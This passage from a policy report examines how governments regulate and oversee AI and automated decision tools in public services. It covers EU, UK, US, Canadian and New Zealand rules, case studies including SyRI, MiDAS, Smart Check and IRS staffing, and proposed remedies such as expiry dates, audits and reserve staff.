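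Less thorough human review is harder to detect. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* requires agencies to follow a tool's instructions, so if those instructions tell officials to read the full file, an office where they read only the summary is probably breaking the rule. That breach doesn't automatically lead to a new test. CERRE suggests that guidance should list changes to human oversight as changes that may affect compliance, but a formal change is easier to spot than a habit that develops as the backlog grows.

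Changing one tool can also make another work worse. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one system to score patients' risk before surgery and a second to set off alarms afterwards, at thresholds that depend on the score. An update makes the score more accurate for elderly patients, but the alarms may now work worse because their supplier tested them with the old scores. A benefits office could have the same problem if a new sorting tool changed which letters reached its summarizing tool.

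Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a general-purpose chatbot counts as high-risk if its supplier presents it as suitable for almost anything, unless the supplier clearly and consistently excludes high-risk uses. If the supplier has clearly specified that nobody may turn the chatbot into a high-risk system, it also has no duty to give technical documents to an agency that does so anyway. The agency would then be responsible for testing a system it knows little about.

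Some summarizing tools may be exempt from the act's high-risk duties, because the act makes an exception for tools that only prepare for an assessment and pose no significant risk. The supplier initially decides whether its tool qualifies. According to the law firm Freshfields, the draft guidelines make clear that human involvement alone does not take a system out of the high-risk class.

Outsiders depend largely on the agency itself to learn that it has extended a tool's use. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, a public body must assess how a high-risk system will affect people's rights before first using it, and send the results to the regulator. Afterwards it must update the assessment if it considers that something has changed. Claimants may be better placed to report an extension, because agencies will have to tell people when a high-risk system helps to decide their case.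 Asylum seekers in Britain receive no such notice about the summaries.

None of these high-risk duties apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses that matter here, mainly because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An agency that introduces a benefits tool in November 2027 could therefore have 32 months before the duties apply. It might keep the exemption even if it used the tool for new claimants during that time, as long as it did not redesign the tool.

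### When a human signature is not enough

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorizes with suitable safeguards. Agencies have mostly relied on the word "solely", because a decision seems to fall outside the article if an official signs it.

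In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

The same reasoning could apply to an agency whose staff nearly always follow a tool. Suppose officials check each recommendation carefully at first and later approve almost all unread. The software has not changed, but the agency may now be making automated decisions. This is one of the few rules under which less careful checking can matter in itself. The lapse in checking is difficult to prove, though, because officials might follow 98% of a tool's recommendations out of habit or because the recommendations are good.

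Article 22 of the GDPR does not require anyone to show that a tool is accurate. Another article requires an agency to review its data protection assessment when the risk changes, but the agency has to recognize the change. The European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that these amendments were still under negotiation after the AI Act changes had become law.

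Unlike SCHUFA, Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the limits on automated decisions. It generally permits those with serious effects, provided that people receive information about them and can comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. A decision counts as automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can specify by regulation what that phrase means.

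The British act does not require a new accuracy test just because a tool is used on a new group of cases. The act's safeguards could apply if officials review cases less thoroughly, but the person affected would need to know how the official reached the decision. If an asylum caseworker signs a decision after reading only a summary, an applicant who doesn't know about the summary cannot argue that the caseworker's review was too limited.

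### Rules that governments set for their own agencies

In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), the White House Office of Management and Budget requires US federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects and keep monitoring it. The memorandum, known as M-25-21, treats AI as high-impact when a decision with serious consequences rests mainly on its output. It presumes that tools are high-impact if they serve as a principal basis for decisions on important benefits, immigration status or sentencing.

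Its definition of a "significant modification" is close to this report's definition of an extension. It covers changes to the software or to the conditions in which staff use it, if they make earlier evaluations misleading. Using the tool for a much wider group of claimants could count, and so could a change in practice where staff stop reading the file. But each agency sets its own rules for retesting after such a change, and the reviewer who checks its impact assessment works for the same agency.

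The memorandum also leaves out several of the cases where testing matters most. Its minimum safeguards do not apply to small, short pilots or to systems that follow only rules written by people. The second exemption would probably exclude Robodebt's averaging and the part of VA's software that applies fixed rules to survivors' claims. The AI Act similarly does not cover every automated decision system, as the Commission's draft guidelines confirm. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a safeguard that would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". A manager with 100,000 people waiting could easily argue that a six-month test is such an impediment.

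Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the tools. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. VA said it had complied for 90 high-impact uses and had retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Energy Department reclassified tools as not high-impact, which freed them from the requirements. The Departments of Homeland Security, Justice, and Health and Human Services had not published updated inventories. Homeland Security runs immigration enforcement, and Justice runs the immigration courts.

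FedScoop found that very few agencies had used waivers. The Energy Department had one, for a document search tool at a nuclear weapons laboratory. So backlogged agencies show little sign of using waivers to avoid the tests. They may not need waivers if they can reclassify a tool or leave their inventory out of date. The memorandum gives the public no rights, so a claimant cannot sue over a missing test. Congress had no more success when it asked VA, in the PACT Act, to keep people involved in granting benefits.

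Canada's rules are more open. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department to publish an impact assessment before it puts a system into use and to update the assessment when the system's functionality or scope changes. The directive covers tools that support officials as well as those that replace them, including tools based on fixed rules. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* adds that a significant modification requires a new assessment. Before launch, departments must also publish at least a summary of the findings of any required peer review, according to the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

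A Canadian lawyer can compare a client's case with the purpose the department gave for the system in its published assessment. That doesn't help much if staff have stopped checking its output, because the assessment would look the same. The assessment is also mainly a questionnaire that the department fills in about its own system, so the department can update it without testing the tool on new cases.

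| Rule | Does a new group of cases trigger a new test? | Does a thinner check? | Who is likely to notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Yes, if it falls outside the stated purpose; otherwise unclear | Unclear, though it may breach the instructions | The agency, or claimants who know about the tool |
| GDPR | No accuracy test; a review if the risk changes | No, but it may make the decision an automated one | The person affected or a data protection authority |
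| UK act | No | No, but it may bring in safeguards | The person affected, if they find out |
| US memorandum | Often, under the agency's own retesting rules | Possibly, under the same rules | The agency's AI officer |
| Canadian directive | An updated assessment, not necessarily a test | Only if the department treats it as a significant change | Anyone who reads the published assessment |

### A ministry that stopped writing its rules

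New Zealand's Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment, which includes the immigration service, was still drafting an AI policy at the start of 2026. Staff and their union had submitted almost 90 comments, some of them about how the ministry would assess risks and approve new uses. *MBIE abandons AI policy in same month AI expansion recommended* (Pennington, 2026) reports that the ministry abandoned the policy in March. According to internal papers, it wanted to "normalise" AI and manage it through its existing oversight of technology.

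That month, seven people tested Microsoft's Copilot for drafting ministers' replies to letters from the public. The assessment, a joint study with Victoria University, found that Copilot saved a useful amount of time but also invented content. Most staff accepted the first draft or made only small changes, which, according to the study, increased the risk of errors. The study nevertheless described human review as robust and recommended extending AI to "all common processes" within two years, including briefings and drafts of Cabinet papers.

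A test on letters is poor evidence that the tool will work on Cabinet papers, where a missing fact can affect a whole policy. But the recommendation was to expand use gradually, with human review, and the ministry has not said whether it accepts this. The ministry has since begun testing AI agents, which carry out several steps by themselves, on ministers' letters.

The pressure seems to have come from job cuts more than a backlog. The government was then deciding how many public-service jobs to cut, largely through greater use of AI, and eventually settled on almost 9,000. The ministry may have had good reason to prefer existing controls to another policy document. But it did not tell staff it had dropped the policy, and it took more than 100 working days to release the papers, so hardly anyone outside the ministry could question the decision.

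### How three systems ended

Binding rules set in advance matter less if an agency can easily stop using a bad tool. The Netherlands and Michigan offer examples of what it takes to stop using one.

SyRI was a Dutch system that combined records from different government bodies to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Legislation from 2014 authorized the system, and the government used it in poorer neighborhoods. Civil-rights groups sued in March 2018, and in February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the SyRI law violated the right to private life. The government had kept the risk model secret, so neither the people it flagged nor the judges could check it. The court did not object in general to using data to find fraud.

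The government stopped using SyRI and did not appeal. It lost little by stopping, because the newspaper de Volkskrant had reported in 2019 that SyRI's projects had found no fraud. Interest in combining records continued, and in 2024 the Dutch Senate approved a broader law on data sharing between agencies, which critics called "Super SyRI".

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a computer system that compared claims with employers' records and could issue fraud accusations without an official reviewing the case. It sometimes spread earnings evenly over weeks in which people had not worked, much as Robodebt later did. Penalties reached four times the disputed benefits. According to news reports, the agency cut its staff by about a third around the time of the launch.

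The agency ended fully automatic fraud findings in 2015, after claimants and the United Auto Workers union sued. By 2017 it had reviewed 62,784 findings from those years. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 that the computer made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that staff had some part in. Staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so the difference in rates does not measure how much they helped, but a 44% error rate is very high for a process with human review.

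Michigan ended the automatic accusations in less than two years, and a 2017 state law then prohibited them. Repairing the damage took much longer. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement in 2022, on top of earlier refunds. The agency was able to remove this function long before it could replace MiDAS, which remained its main system for handling claims. It chose the consulting company Deloitte to build a replacement only in 2022.

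Amsterdam withdrew Smart Check much earlier. The city wanted a fairer way to choose which welfare applications to investigate, and designed the model to be easy to explain. Early tests showed that it wrongly flagged applicants with a migrant background too often, so the developers adjusted it. In 2023 the city tried it on about 1,600 real applications. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. The alderman in charge ended the project that November, and caseworkers continued to choose cases.

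This is how a pilot should work. The city had measured the tool against its own staff, who were still there to continue the work. The failed adjustment also shows the risk of extending a tool's use, since the bias appeared corrected on old cases but then changed direction on new applicants.

All three systems checked for fraud or error, so ending them, like ending Robodebt, did not leave people waiting longer for help. These cases show that courts and elected officials can stop an enforcement tool, sometimes after years of harm, but they are weak evidence about tools an agency needs to answer the public.

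### Fewer staff at the tax agency and Social Security

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) is a harder test. Its staff fell from about 102,000 to about 74,000 during 2025, according to the Associated Press' *IRS did better than expected after slashing staff, except on the phone*. Axios' *IRS staffing crunch could slow tax refunds, watchdog report says* (2026) reports that the agency had about 2 million unresolved cases in December, more than twice the pre-pandemic level. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the department was working on AI to improve customer service and relieve the call centers.

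The staff cuts came from the Trump administration's campaign to shrink the federal workforce, not from any proof that AI could do the work. The IRS had paused its 23 technology modernization projects in early 2025 to reconsider its priorities, MeriTalk reports, and taxpayers complained widely that its AI tools were unhelpful.

Replacing the staff was slow. The IRS had approval to hire 2,200 people to process returns for the 2026 season but had only 50 in place by late December. Training takes 60 to 80 days, so someone who started when the season opened on 26 January would have finished between 27 March and 16 April, counting calendar days. Most returns are due on 15 April. An agency that plans to hire people if its software fails could find that most of the period in which it needs them has passed before they are trained.

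Even so, refunds went out better than Erin Collins, the national taxpayer advocate, had expected, and the agency put a complicated new tax law into effect in time. Long-established computer systems process most returns with little human attention. People who did need help often struggled to get it. Collins's office, which helps taxpayers in difficulty, had shrunk from 1,971 employees to 1,475, according to Accounting Today's *Taxpayer Advocate foresees tax season challenges at IRS*. That is worrying for anyone a tool treats wrongly, because correcting the mistake usually requires a person.

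In November 2025, the trade publication Tax Notes reported that the IRS was introducing AI agents from Salesforce for its lawyers, its appeals office and the taxpayer advocate's staff. Salesforce said the agents could not make final decisions. But these offices help catch the IRS's mistakes, and they now have fewer experienced people to check the agents' work.

The Social Security Administration announced in February 2025 that it would reduce its staff from about 57,000 to 50,000, a 12% cut. It also put an AI agent on its national phone line, and said in mid-2025 that automation was handling about 40% of calls. If the agency had to switch that automation off, its staff would face about two-thirds more calls, because they would have to take all of them instead of about 60%.

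The agency reported shorter phone waits and a drop in pending disability claims from about 1.2 million to 950,000. But it had also moved about 1,000 employees from local offices to the phones, so the shorter waits do not show how well the AI works. People who visited those offices may have waited longer.

Both agencies have made it harder to return to human work, even though no one has yet shown that the new tools are good enough. Neither is publicly known to have kept a seriously faulty tool to stop a backlog from returning, which would be the strongest evidence of lost control.

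| Case | Know | Correct | Change | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SyRI | No; even the judges could not check the model | Poorly; people seldom knew it had flagged them | Yes | Yes, after the ruling |
| MiDAS | Not until reviews after the harm | Too late for many people | Yes | The automatic accusations, but not the whole system |
| Smart Check | Yes, through the pilot | Yes; caseworkers still investigated | Yes, though the adjustment failed | Yes |
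| IRS | Partly; watchdogs report on cases and complaints | Often slowly, for people who need staff | Yes, for the new tax law | Untested for its AI tools |
| Social Security phone agent | Partly; the agency publishes few details | Through staff, if callers can reach them | No good evidence | Untested |

Smart Check looks best in the table partly because it never grew beyond a pilot, and a small tool is easy to understand and switch off. The MiDAS and IRS cases suggest that an agency can keep the power to change its rules while losing some of its ability to help individuals, and a minister may not notice that loss.

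### Remedies that could work under pressure

*AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026), written for the Open Rights Group, proposes that British agencies obtain authorization for each use of an AI system and apply again before giving it a new purpose. Such a rule would work well for official expansions. VA would have needed approval to extend its evidence sheets from blood pressure to asthma, and someone could have asked to see the accuracy figures first.

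Separate approval for every small change would take too long. M-25-21 encourages agencies to streamline approval for closely related uses with similar risks, which is sensible if they also test a few cases of each new kind. The authorization should also cover the procedure officials follow when using the tool. Suppose officials in a pilot opened the original letters in 95% of cases. The benefits office's software could record how often officials open the letters, and the authorization could require a new test if the share fell below 80%. An official can open a letter without reading it, but managers would at least notice if most officials stopped opening them.

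Mackenzie-Gray Scott also recommends expiry dates for systems that pose a high risk to human rights. Use of a tool would then end automatically unless the agency produced new evidence. If the asylum summaries had a 12-month limit, the Home Office would have to complete an evaluation by April 2027 to keep using them.

But a deadline is not very convincing if everyone knows the agency can't manage without the tool. If the invented benefits office had cut its staff from 100 to 70, letting the authorization lapse would add 350 people a week to the queue, and whoever decided on renewal would be under great pressure to approve it. Making approvals expire separately for each group of cases would help. If depression claims were a tenth of the total, stopping the tool only for them would add about 35 people a week.

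Random audits could provide the evidence for renewal if the auditors choose the files themselves and do not report to the managers who promised to shorten the queue. Mackenzie-Gray Scott wants a public authority with enforcement powers to regulate government AI. Such an authority could order an agency to stop using a tool on the kinds of cases where it failed.

Agencies could also publish the limits of their testing in language that claimants and their lawyers can understand. The benefits office might state that it tested summaries of letters about back and joint conditions in March and that officials read the full file as well. Someone with depression would then have a reason to ask for a check by hand. A fraud team could reasonably keep some details secret but still publish the error rate and the groups it tested.

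Agencies need to check contract terms before they sign. British public bodies have more than 1,500 AI contracts worth a reported £3.35 billion, according to Mackenzie-Gray Scott. An agency that cannot get its data back or test a new version of the software will find it hard to leave a contract, however good the law is. M-25-21 tells US agencies to consider terms that prevent this kind of dependence.

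All these remedies work better if the agency keeps some spare staff. Suppose the benefits office cuts its staff to 85 instead of 70. With the tool, 70 officials can handle the 1,050 weekly claims, and the other 15 can each re-read ten randomly chosen files from scratch, which audits 150 claims a week, or about 14% of the total. If the office has to switch the tool off, all 85 can decide claims by hand, and the queue grows by 200 a week instead of 350.

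Officials should take turns doing this work so that they don't forget how to read a full file. The New Zealand study similarly suggested that new staff work without AI for their first six months. The reserve costs the benefits office half of the 30 salaries it could have saved, which a finance ministry will probably see as waste. The ministry would have to agree to the reserve before the cuts, because the IRS's experience suggests that an agency can't quickly hire people back once it needs them.
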